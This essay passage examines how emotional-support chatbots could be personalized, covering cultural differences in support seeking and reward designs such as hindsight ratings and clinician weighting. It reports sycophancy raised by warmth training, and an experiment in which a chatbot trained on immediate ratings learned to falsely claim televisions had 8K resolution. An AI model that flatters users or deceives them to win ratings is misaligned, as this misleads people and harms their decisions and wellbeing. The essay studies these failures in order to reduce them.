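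Training for a warm manner can have a similar side effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The steering vector in the month-long UK trial raised sycophancy along with friendliness. A reply can still be warm without agreeing, as the good reply to the angry tenant shows.

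The effects of reward and memory are difficult to separate in a real product. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew changed both, so we can't tell from it how much memory contributed to the sycophancy.

### Effects on the person who gets the advice

The memory studies measured only the chatbot's replies. Jain and colleagues point out that they didn't examine whether more agreeable advice changes a person's mood, self-image or behaviour.

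Cheng and colleagues addressed part of that question in *Science* in 2026. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, AI systems validated people's actions more often than other humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical, and people could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. The article's title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, states its main conclusion. Prosocial intentions are intentions to act for another person's benefit, which in Ines's case might mean calling her friend to hear the other side.

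This evidence is about how a reply affects the person, which is a later step than the one the memory studies examine. It also makes the rating problem worse, because people may trust the advice that leaves them less inclined to repair a relationship. But people don't always act on their intentions. Ines might feel sure on Tuesday night that she was right to block her friend, then unblock her on Wednesday after talking to her sister.

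## Cultural differences in preferred support

In the examples so far, Ines and Tom have told the chatbot about their quarrel and wanted sympathy or advice. Ines could also phone her sister, talk about a television series for half an hour and feel better without mentioning her friend. Psychologists have found that how much people rely on each kind of support depends partly on their culture. Most of this research is about people supporting each other. It can show whether people seeking support want different things and what relieves them, but none of it tested a personalized reward.

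### Explicit and implicit support

*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) defines *explicit support* as telling others about a particular problem and getting advice, practical help or comfort from them. *Implicit support* is the comfort people get from spending time with others, or just thinking of them, without disclosing or discussing the problem.

Their review, largely of their own studies, compares European Americans with Asians and Asian Americans, most of whom had Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese backgrounds. The Asians and Asian Americans reported seeking explicit support less. They were more likely than European Americans to expect others to help without being asked, to think people should solve their own problems, and to worry that asking would burden others, disrupt harmony or make them lose face. Only these worries about relationships accounted for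 the difference in seeking support.

In an experiment with couples, one partner had to prepare a speech while the other worked on a puzzle, and a hidden camera recorded them. Asian Americans asked their partner for more help when the partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

People who keep quiet to avoid burdening others might tell a chatbot more than they tell anyone they know, because a chatbot is never busy with something else. These experiments didn't test whether they do. Worry about burdening others also isn't confined to one culture. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of US adults, not wanting to burden someone was the most common reason given for choosing a chatbot.

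Korean and European American students also kept a diary for a week. European Americans were more satisfied with their day the more people they had told about its most stressful event. For Koreans, contact with others was associated with a better day whether or not they mentioned the event. Koreans who told more people were also more satisfied, but they felt more regret and shame. A chatbot that asked such a student only for a satisfaction rating would miss the regret and shame.

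### An experiment with a stressful speech

*Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (Taylor, Welch and colleagues, 2007), one of the studies behind the review, reports an experiment with 81 undergraduates in California, 41 Asian or Asian American and 40 European American. They spent three minutes preparing a speech and then did one of three randomly assigned writing tasks. Some wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support (explicit support). Others wrote about what mattered to them in a group they were close to (implicit support). A control group recommended campus landmarks for a tour.

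Everyone then counted backward from 2,083 by 13s for five minutes while the experimenter urged them to go faster. After that, they gave the speech. The researchers compared distress and saliva levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, before and after these tasks. In the table, higher numbers mean a larger rise in stress. A distress score of 0 is the average change among all participants, and cortisol changes are on a logarithmic scale.

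| Writing task | Distress, Asian and Asian American | Distress, European American | Cortisol, Asian and Asian American | Cortisol, European American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter asking for support | 0.63 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Important group | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| Campus landmarks | −0.19 | 0.16 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

The effect of the writing task on distress and cortisol differed between the two cultural groups (p = 0.03 for each). The comparisons within each group are less certain, because there were only 13 or 14 people per task. Among the Asian and Asian American students, the letter led to more distress than writing about a group (p = 0.05), but the difference in cortisol was just short of significant. Among the European Americans, no difference in distress was significant. Heart rate and blood pressure showed no effects.

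Taylor and colleagues conclude that each group benefits more from the form of support that suits its culture. But neither form did significantly better than writing about campus landmarks in either group. The results are better evidence that the wrong form can add to stress than that the right one relieves it.

Nobody answered the letters, so the extra stress came from preparing to ask for help. This matters for chatbots because users normally have to describe a problem before getting any support. A reward model scores only the reply, so the score won't reflect the stress if it came from typing the message. People who find typing it stressful enough may never send a message.

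### Who gives comfort and who gives practical help

People also differ in the support they give. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Culture and social support provision*, asked people about their social interactions over the past 24 hours. European Americans reported giving emotional support more often than help with the problem, while Japanese participants reported the opposite. A second study asked about supporting someone close who faced a major source of stress. European Americans again reported giving more emotional support, but Japanese participants reported giving about equal amounts of both. So even the average Japanese preference for giving help with the problem depended on the situation.

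The thesis *Lending a Helping Hand?* found no overall difference between European Americans and Asian Americans in how they feel when someone asks them directly for support. An unplanned later analysis found that Asian American men reported feeling more responsible for the person asking, and less negative toward them, than European American men did. If that result holds up, some people who keep quiet to avoid being a burden may be overestimating how much others would mind.

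People don't necessarily give the kind of support they would like to receive. But a planner that learns by copying human supporters will learn whatever is normal among them and apply it to everyone.

### Silence and brooding in different settings

Suppose Ines never mentions the quarrel to her sister. A clinician might see this as avoidance, and it could be, if she fears hearing that she was partly to blame. But if her sister has exams that week and would lie awake worrying, Ines may be acting out of consideration. Kim and colleagues warn that people often mistake unfamiliar ways of coping for maladaptive ones. A chatbot that keeps urging Ines to open up could make the same mistake.

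Silence can do harm even in cultures where it is normal. Kim and colleagues note that a teacher or manager may mistake it for contentment and miss harassment or trouble at work. Company alone is also less likely to bring the practical help that some problems require. But if Ines enjoys the evening with her sister and phones her friend the next day, keeping quiet has done her no harm.

Culture may also affect how much dwelling on a hurt harms people. In *The Impact of Culture on Adaptive Versus Maladaptive Self-Reflection*, Grossmann and Kross (2010) compared Americans with Russians, whose culture they describe as tending to brood. In their first study, self-reflection was associated with fewer depressive symptoms among Russians than among Americans. In the second, students recalled and analyzed a recent experience that, like Ines's quarrel, had made them angry at someone. The Russians were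 less distressed afterwards and, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians Brood but Americans Get Depressed*, less likely to blame the other person.

The difference seemed to come from *self-distancing*, which means looking at an experience from the outside rather than reliving it. The Russians did this more, and it statistically accounted for the difference in how they reacted. If self-distancing is the cause, how often Ines goes over the phone call may matter less than whether she sees it only through her own eyes. A chatbot could help by asking how the call might have looked to someone else in the room.

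Choi and Miyamoto, in *Cultural Differences in Rumination and Psychological Correlates*, report a similar pattern from earlier research on East Asians. Asian Americans and South Koreans ruminate more than European Americans, but their rumination is less strongly associated with symptoms such as depression. Choi and Miyamoto propose that this depends partly on people's beliefs about why someone ruminates. A student who broods over a failed exam may be trying to do better next time (self-improvement) or doubting that they ever could (self-doubt).

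In one study, people who associated rumination with self-doubt showed a different link between rumination and mental health, which partly explained the cultural difference. Among Asians in the United States, those with more exposure to American culture were more likely to see rumination as self-doubt. However, the questions were about an exam, so the findings may not apply to losing a friendship, where there may be no second chance. A weaker association with depression doesn't mean rumination is harmless, and correlations can't show which came first.

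These results imply that any reward that penalizes conversations about the same hurt once they reach a fixed number would interrupt some people who are making progress.

### Attitudes to chatbots in seven countries

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands in November 2025. Overall, 28.9% had used a chatbot for emotional support. The share was 59% in the UK, 49% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29% in Italy, 25% in Germany and about 20% in France and the Netherlands.

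These shares probably aren't good estimates for whole populations. The participants came from an online panel, and their age and education differed between countries. The survey also counted managing stress and personal reflection as emotional support. In Pew's survey three months later, the figure for US adults was only 10%.

Users' most common purpose was managing stress and anxiety (49.4%), followed by curiosity (44.9%), encouragement (42.5%) and working through emotions (41.3%). About 30% wanted help with a relationship and 18% wanted company when lonely. Users valued constant availability most, then low cost and the chance to express feelings without being judged. Some also shared a recent message they had sent to a chatbot. The messages about wellbeing had a similar mix of topics across countries, including stress, loneliness and conflicts with other people.

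British and American users trusted chatbots more, saw more benefits in them and were keener to use them than users on the European mainland. The Dutch were the most sceptical. People who were religious, married or partnered, aged 25 to 44 or of high social status also tended to be more positive. After adjusting for such characteristics, Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that country explained only 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in attitudes.

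The figure shows that people in the same country still differ a great deal, even after the adjustment. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that demographics account for most of the variation. A developer who knows only that a user lives in the Netherlands would have a poor basis for guessing whether that user trusts chatbots. The survey also didn't test whether people would pick comfort or advice in a conversation.

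All seven countries are Western, so the survey can't show whether the differences that Kim and colleagues describe extend to chatbots. Language may also explain part of the gap. Amat-Lefort and colleagues point out that models write less naturally in languages other than English, so British and American users may be more enthusiastic because they get a better product.

### What Chinese users asked for

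If culture largely determined which support people prefer, users from one country should design similar chatbots. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness a tool called ChatLab for seven to ten days. They designed it for users from mainland China, with a Chinese interface and 70 Mandarin voices. Participants described themselves and the chatbot they wanted in open text boxes, and could choose its voice and avatar.

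The Chinese users built very different chatbots. Some wanted emotional support, while others wanted help confronting a source of stress, intellectual conversation, something like therapy, or a chatbot that mirrored themselves. They also shaped their relationship with the chatbot to encourage open and honest conversation. A developer who expected Chinese users to prefer implicit support might not have predicted this.

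The study is small, and people who volunteer to talk to a chatbot for a week are probably more willing than most to disclose. Zheng and colleagues also encouraged participants to try different designs, which would have increased the variety, and did not set out to test whether the chatbots helped. Still, participants could say what they wanted, so the system didn't have to infer it from their nationality. Some asked for even more control, including adjustable memory, while others wanted the chatbot to learn about them from their online activity and surroundings.

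### Validation in English and Japanese

Developers who want to serve several languages often translate existing data. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies *emotional validation*, telling someone that their feelings make sense, in English and Japanese. Part of its Japanese data is a machine translation of ESConv, which bilingual raters scored 5.6 out of 7 on average. But even a good translation keeps the original supporters' choices, including when they offered validation. A model trained on this part of the data would learn to write Japanese while following the habits of ESConv's English-speaking crowd workers.

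Pang and colleagues also tested whether language models can identify when validation is appropriate. About 36% of the replies in their test data were validating, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, predicted that roughly 90% should be. It overestimated the share in both languages.

It's less clear to what extent this is a mistake. In a separate set of 200 messages, half of which had received a validating reply, native speakers judged validation appropriate for about two thirds, while Llama chose it for nearly all. The speakers therefore favored more validation than the original supporters had given, but less than Llama chose. Speakers of the same language agreed only moderately about when to validate, so a single rate of validation for Japanese or English would suit many users badly.

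### Starting with a guess about culture

Developers could give a chatbot a *cultural prior*, a starting guess about a new user's preferences based on the group they seem to belong to. In the earlier example, listeners choose a listening reply 80% of the time and advice seekers choose one 30% of the time. Suppose that 40% of users who write in Japanese are listeners and the rest are advice seekers. If Yuki writes her first message in Japanese, the chatbot should guess that she is an advice seeker. That guess would be wrong for 40% of such users, compared with 50% if the chatbot guessed at random.

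Under Bayes' rule, the starting guess has less influence as Yuki makes more choices. The table shows the probability that a user is a listener after choosing the listening reply each time, for three starting guesses. All the numbers are invented.

| Listening replies chosen | Starting guess 40% | Starting guess 60% | Starting guess 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% | 12% |
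| 2 | 83% | 91% | 27% |
| 3 | 93% | 97% | 50% |

With moderate starting guesses, the 20-point gap between two groups shrinks to about four points after three choices. In the last column, the developers start from a stereotype, such as the belief that hardly anyone who writes in Japanese wants to be listened to. After Yuki chooses the listening reply three times, the system still assigns equal probability to advice and listening as Yuki's preference.

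It might take even longer if the system gives its initial guess so much weight that it rarely offers Yuki a listening reply. The system should therefore offer both kinds of reply at first, or ask her which she prefers, and a direct request from her should override the guess.

Some developers have built cultural information into the system itself. *Affective-CARA* (Pussadeniya, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2025) presents a chatbot that looks up a user's culture in a database of emotions and norms, and trains with a reward that includes cultural appropriateness. The database started from StereoKG, a collection of 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious groups. Pussadeniya and colleagues describe these entries as stereotypes, but argue that a system needs to know about stereotypes to detect and reduce them. They report that their corrections lowered a measure of bias across the whole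 database by 61%. However, an entry that is accurate on average could still be wrong about Yuki, and a reward for matching it would train the chatbot to treat her as a typical member of her group.

Language and nationality are also poor indicators of culture. Yuki might have grown up in São Paulo, or write in Japanese only because her phone is set to it. A surname would be an even worse guide, because according to Taylor and colleagues, differences in seeking support shrink over the generations after migration and disappear by the third. Willingness to ask for support can also change with what a person has been thinking about. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, Asian Americans were less willing to seek support after writing about the goals of a group that mattered to them than after writing about their own goals.

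A model could still stereotype users if their profiles left out nationality, because it could pick up on the language of their messages, as a model did on favourite colours in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Developers could test for this by giving a chatbot the same message and history of choices in two languages and comparing the replies.

It matters whose preferences a reward model learned from. ESConv's conversations are in English, and its seekers had all agreed to describe a problem to a stranger. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment include raters from several countries, but they mostly rated ordinary conversations rather than emotional support. More countries and languages would help, but a dataset of ratings will always miss people who would rather not bring up the problem at all. Someone who feels better after talking to her sister about television leaves no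 rating for a reward model to learn from.

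## Reward designs and limits that could reduce the harm

If Ines's ratings are a poor guide to what helps her, a developer can add other evidence to the reward or limit what her ratings can change. Researchers have proposed several ways to do each, but their experiments mostly show whether a different reward changes a chatbot's replies, usually with simulated users. None of the experiments described below fits a reward to one person and then checks how that person is coping weeks later.

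### Rewarding how someone feels the next day

Suppose Ines rates a listening reply 4, and her distress is unchanged the next day. She rates a reply that helps her reappraise the phone call only 3, but it lowers her distress the next day by one point. A reward based on ratings alone favours listening. The developer could instead use

reward = rating + w × improvement

Listening still scores 4 and reappraisal now scores 3 + w, so the choice switches to reappraisal when w exceeds 1, that is, when one point less distress tomorrow counts for more than one star tonight.

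A developer, a clinician or Ines herself would have to set w, because the system can't simply learn it from her ratings. If her ratings are unrelated to her later relief, the value of w that best predicts them is zero. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, argues that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that rewards later outcomes such as less regret and sustained progress toward goals. This would let Ines decide whether later effects count, but probably not how much.

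The improvement is also hard to measure for one person. Suppose Ines rates her distress from 1 to 10 every day, and events outside the chat make her ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2. The system would need about 63 evenings with each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The quarrel should be long over by then. Developers could pool many users' reports to learn what usually helps, but the improvement term would then no longer be personal, and what helps most people may be wrong for Ines.

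### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Researchers have avoided the wait by simulating what happens after a reply. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that rewarded a chatbot for drawing out positive emotion. *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes RLFF-ESC, a method that looks further ahead.

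- The chatbot writes four replies at the same point in a conversation.
- After each reply, the chatbot continues the conversation with a language model that plays the seeker, for at most eight turns.
- Another language model, the critic, judges whether the seeker's problem has been solved, on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" (−1) to "significantly better" (+1). The simulation stops early if the score is high enough.
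- The original reply then gets a reward of (final score + 1/number of turns) / 2.

The second term favours quick relief. Suppose a consoling reply brings Ines to a score of 0.6 in two turns, while a reply that opens a harder conversation brings her to 0.8 in seven. The first gets a reward of (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and the second (0.8 + 0.14)/2 = 0.47, even though the second leaves her better off. Yang and colleagues convert these rewards into yes-or-no labels before training a reward model on them, so the two replies get different labels only if the cut-off falls between their rewards.

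On ESConv, a small Qwen model trained this way solved the simulated seeker's problem in 41.5% of conversations, compared with 28.5% for the best competing method and 30.8% for GPT-4o without this training. On the synthetic ExTES dialogues, the advantage was only about two points. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology preferred the trained model's replies to those of the best competitor in 74% of comparisons.

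However, the method looks ahead only to the end of the chat. In one example that counts as a success, a simulated seeker with trouble sleeping says it feels hopeful about trying some changes. The critic scores the conversation 0.8 before the seeker has had a night to try them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess changes in real users' emotional intensity.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, give credit to individual replies as well as to their later effects. An LLM judge tracks three unmet needs, for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and a reply's reward is the drop in

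distance = √(cognitive² + affective² + proactive²)

If Ines's needs are 3, 4 and 0, the distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the affective need, the 4, lowers the distance to 3 and earns 2. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so the chatbot can't raise its total by upsetting Ines and then consoling her. But the count restarts with each conversation. If she arrives at 5 and leaves at 1 on twenty evenings in a row, the chatbot earns 4 points each evening, with no penalty for her coming back.

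MICA standardizes each turn's immediate reward and the total reward from that turn onward, then mixes them with weights that add up to 1. The researchers show that, under simplifying assumptions, equal weights minimize an upper bound on the noise in training. They don't claim that equal weights give the best support, and they treat the weighting as a setting to tune by experiment. A developer who copied this approach would be choosing the weights by benchmark performance. On the benchmark, which uses simulated users and an LLM judge, assigning credit turn by turn works better than scoring whole conversations. MICA raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 68.9 to 84.2, while a method that gives each conversation a single score reached 73.6.

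The reward in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) is closer to a measured outcome. A language model receives ten conversations, with the help-seekers' ratings of their own negative emotion before and after each, and predicts the final rating for a new conversation. Developers could instead give it ratings from the following week, if they had collected any.

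### Rating advice after the outcome

A developer could also keep using ratings but ask for them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with shopping advice. A customer who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot about three models, decides whether to buy one and rates the chatbot. When the researchers trained chatbots on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the value of customers' purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

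An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations. In the alternative method, a language model first simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding out that the television lacks 8K, and a simulated customer then rates the advice. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

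Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Outcome for real shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
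| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the data in the first row would have seen no reason to change its training. This result is the strongest evidence from real people that a delayed rating can correct an immediate one, but it comes from a task where the truth is easy to check.

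Ines's case is harder in two ways. Unlike a television's resolution, her feelings next week depend partly on what the chatbot tells her. If it has convinced her that her friend despises her, she may later rate that reply even more highly. People can also misjudge a conversation's effect days later, as Nils and Rimé's guests seem to have done, so a developer should also ask Ines whether she has spoken to her friend.

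### Adding clinicians' judgments

Clinicians may notice a risk that a user doesn't. A developer could combine their scores with the user's:

reward = (1 − c) × user's rating + c × clinician's score

Suppose Ines rates listening 4 and reappraisal 3, while a clinician rates them 3 and 4.5. If the clinician's ratings have weight c and Ines's have weight 1 − c, listening scores 4 − c and reappraisal scores 3 + 1.5c, so reappraisal ranks higher when c exceeds 0.4. As with w, someone has to justify the choice of c.

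The largest resource for the clinical side is PsychoCounsel-Preference, which Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) present in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*. Working with professors of social work and psychiatry, they wrote seven principles for a good reply. Four cover basics such as empathy and safety. The other three are that a reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their control over decisions and suit their readiness to change. The last principle could favour listening to Ines on the first night and a more active reply once she wants to move on.

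GPT-4o then used the clinicians' principles to score replies that 20 language models had written to about 26,000 client messages. The dataset keeps about 36,000 pairs in which GPT-4o scored one reply clearly higher. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 92% and 85% of the time, and with each other 87% of the time.

A small Llama model trained with this data beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, or 77% when both had to write replies of similar length. GPT-4o was also the judge, but the two therapists clearly preferred the trained model too when they compared 200 pairs of replies. No seeker rated the replies, and the experiment didn't combine the principles with any individual's preferences. Each example is a single message without any history.

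The 87% agreement probably overstates how much clinicians share one standard, because the dataset excluded pairs with similar scores. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), individual clinicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which reply was better only 65.5% of the time, though they agreed more about safety. A developer could therefore give clinicians' judgments the most weight on safety and give the user's preferences more weight elsewhere.

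Using language models instead of clinicians to rate replies is cheaper but can make the replies look better than they are. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), a panel of language models gave synthetic therapy conversations nearly perfect scores, while clinical experts were more reserved. Clinicians can also rate a reply highly without endorsing the chatbot. Licensed therapists in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) rated language models' answers more highly than human therapists', yet only about a quarter of them would recommend the models to patients for general mental health information.

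Clinicians can also be wrong about a particular user. A clinician who reads only Ines's message might favour reappraisal without knowing that her friend has belittled her for years. One who values self-exploration might score a thoughtful question above the practical answer Tom needs before he loses his nerve. If Yuki doesn't want to discuss her problem, a clinician might mistake her usual way of coping for avoidance. These are reasons to let users correct the system. Zhang, Eack and Chen say that a therapist should review their model's replies before any client reads them. That would catch many errors, but it would also rule out the private, late-night conversations that attract people to chatbots.

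### Personal style, shared standards

Another approach is to restrict what a chatbot can personalize. Before personalized chatbots were common, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this in three tiers in *Personalisation within bounds*. National or international rules set limits that nobody can override, the provider adds its own restrictions or requirements, and users adjust the chatbot within both. The paper listed addiction and over-reliance among the risks and paired them with usefulness, since a chatbot that better meets someone's needs is also easier to rely on too much.

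Gârbacea gives a more detailed division, in which developers can freely personalize things like tone, length and format but must keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. Emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users fall in between, where personalization needs safeguards such as openness about what the system has inferred and the right to correct it. The principle is that behaviour can vary if it mainly affects the user, but not if it affects others. This is too permissive by itself for emotional support, because a chatbot that keeps Ines ruminating harms mainly Ines. Protecting users like her therefore depends mostly on the middle category, which has the least precise rules.

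The system could learn that Ines likes short, gentle replies and needs time before hearing another point of view. But it should require as much evidence before agreeing with her as it would with any other user. Its conclusions might still differ between users, since one profile may record years of insults and another a single phone call.

How the reward combines scores also matters. If a developer adds a personal style score to a shared accuracy score, a reply that gives Ines false reassurance can still score well because she loves its style. Rejecting any reply that fails the accuracy check prevents this, but only if the check catches the false reassurance. The LLM judge that Williams and colleagues used let borderline cases through.

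In the Meta study, a profile barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus's judgments. But training for warmth can raise sycophancy, so developers can't assume that changing a model's tone leaves its judgments unchanged. They could test this by sending the model the same unsupported claim with many profiles and checking whether its assessment changes.

Pacing is the hardest part to classify. Waiting a night before suggesting that the friend may have panicked is considerate, but if the chatbot has waited three weeks because Ines never seems ready, the delay has become part of the avoidance.

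### Goals from a calm afternoon

A system could also give more weight to what Ines wants when she isn't upset. When she is calm, she might write, "If I bring up the phone call three nights in a row, ask me what I want to do about it." The system would store this with a date, show it to her regularly and let her change it. It could then reward replies that help with that goal as well as those she likes. Gârbacea similarly recommends prioritizing preferences users specify over those a system infers, and notes that people have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to end up in a filter bubble.

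The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Some of PAIR's real users wanted a push at times, and people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked respectful pushback above emotional warmth. Neither finding shows that a stated goal improves anyone's coping. Goals can also be mistaken or outdated. Tom might ask for help until his message is perfect, but perfecting it is how he has avoided sending it. Ines might promise herself on Sunday to phone her friend, then learn on Tuesday that the friend has been spreading lies about her. Her earlier goal shouldn't outrank that news, and a quick question would help establish whether she still wants to call.

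The system also has to recognize when someone is stuck. Suppose 100 users have each raised the same hurt on three evenings, and 20 of them are stuck while the rest are making progress. A detector that flags 80% of the stuck users and 20% of the others will flag 16 people correctly and 16 wrongly. Because half of the flags are wrong, the chatbot shouldn't refuse to listen. It could offer to go over the call again and ask whether Ines would also like to plan what to say to her friend. Therapists coach relatives in much the same way.

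Varying the support would also let the system learn what it otherwise never could: how Ines responds to other kinds of support and, if it asks the next day, how she feels afterwards. If the chatbot offered something other than listening one time in five, her chance of getting 30 listening replies in a row would fall from the earlier 63% to about 0.1%. But this amounts to experimenting on someone in distress, so the developer should ask for her consent beforehand and stop the variation in a crisis. In the clinical audit, a single calmer reply made later replies only slightly less concerning, so one well-timed suggestion may not be enough.

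### Measuring reliance

None of these rewards protects against dependence unless someone measures it. The 28-day trial that researchers ran with OpenAI shows that dependence can be measured. Its dependence scale and its question about whom people would turn to gave different results, so a developer that published only one such measure could make its product look safer than it is.

A developer should also report how many users get worse, because an average can hide them. The most useful comparison for a personalized system would randomly assign users to a personal reward or a shared one and follow both groups for several months. The developer would also need to contact people who had stopped using the chatbot, because some will have recovered, while others may have left because it made them feel worse.

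### The objection from paternalism

Many people will object to a chatbot that doesn't give Ines the responses she prefers. She is an adult, she knows her friend, and she didn't ask a technology company to manage her recovery. The company may also define improvement badly. If it rewards lower distress, the chatbot could talk her out of justified anger. A company could even claim that a product decision is for users' "wellbeing" when its real purpose is to keep customers.

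One reply is that a developer can't avoid choosing what counts. A reward based only on ratings sets w to zero, so it counts how much Ines likes a message at two in the morning and gives no weight to how she feels the next day. Gârbacea makes the related point that shared rewards also influence people, by imposing the majority's preferences on them. So approval isn't neutral, but that doesn't give the developer any special authority to choose another value.

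A stronger reply is that if Ines opted in on Sunday and can opt out tonight, the chatbot is following her own instruction. Gârbacea argues that satisfying people's current preferences too well could also reduce their autonomy, because they revise those preferences partly through friction and exposure to other ideas. Critics can answer that what Ines wants on a calm afternoon isn't always a better guide than what she wants on a bad night, since on Sunday she may be too optimistic about what she will be able to face. The people who most need an opt-in mode may also never choose it.

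The objection is strongest against hidden steering, such as withholding comfort from Ines without telling her because a reward model predicts that she will be better off. Offering her another way to see the call takes nothing away from her. A developer can defend a default that sometimes offers a different kind of support, as long as it tells users about the default and lets them turn it off. Secretly weighting the reward toward an outcome that the developer has only simulated is much harder to defend. If the chatbot suggests on the third night that Ines plan a message, she should be able to see that the suggestion came from the goal she wrote on Sunday, and to delete the goal if she has changed her mind.
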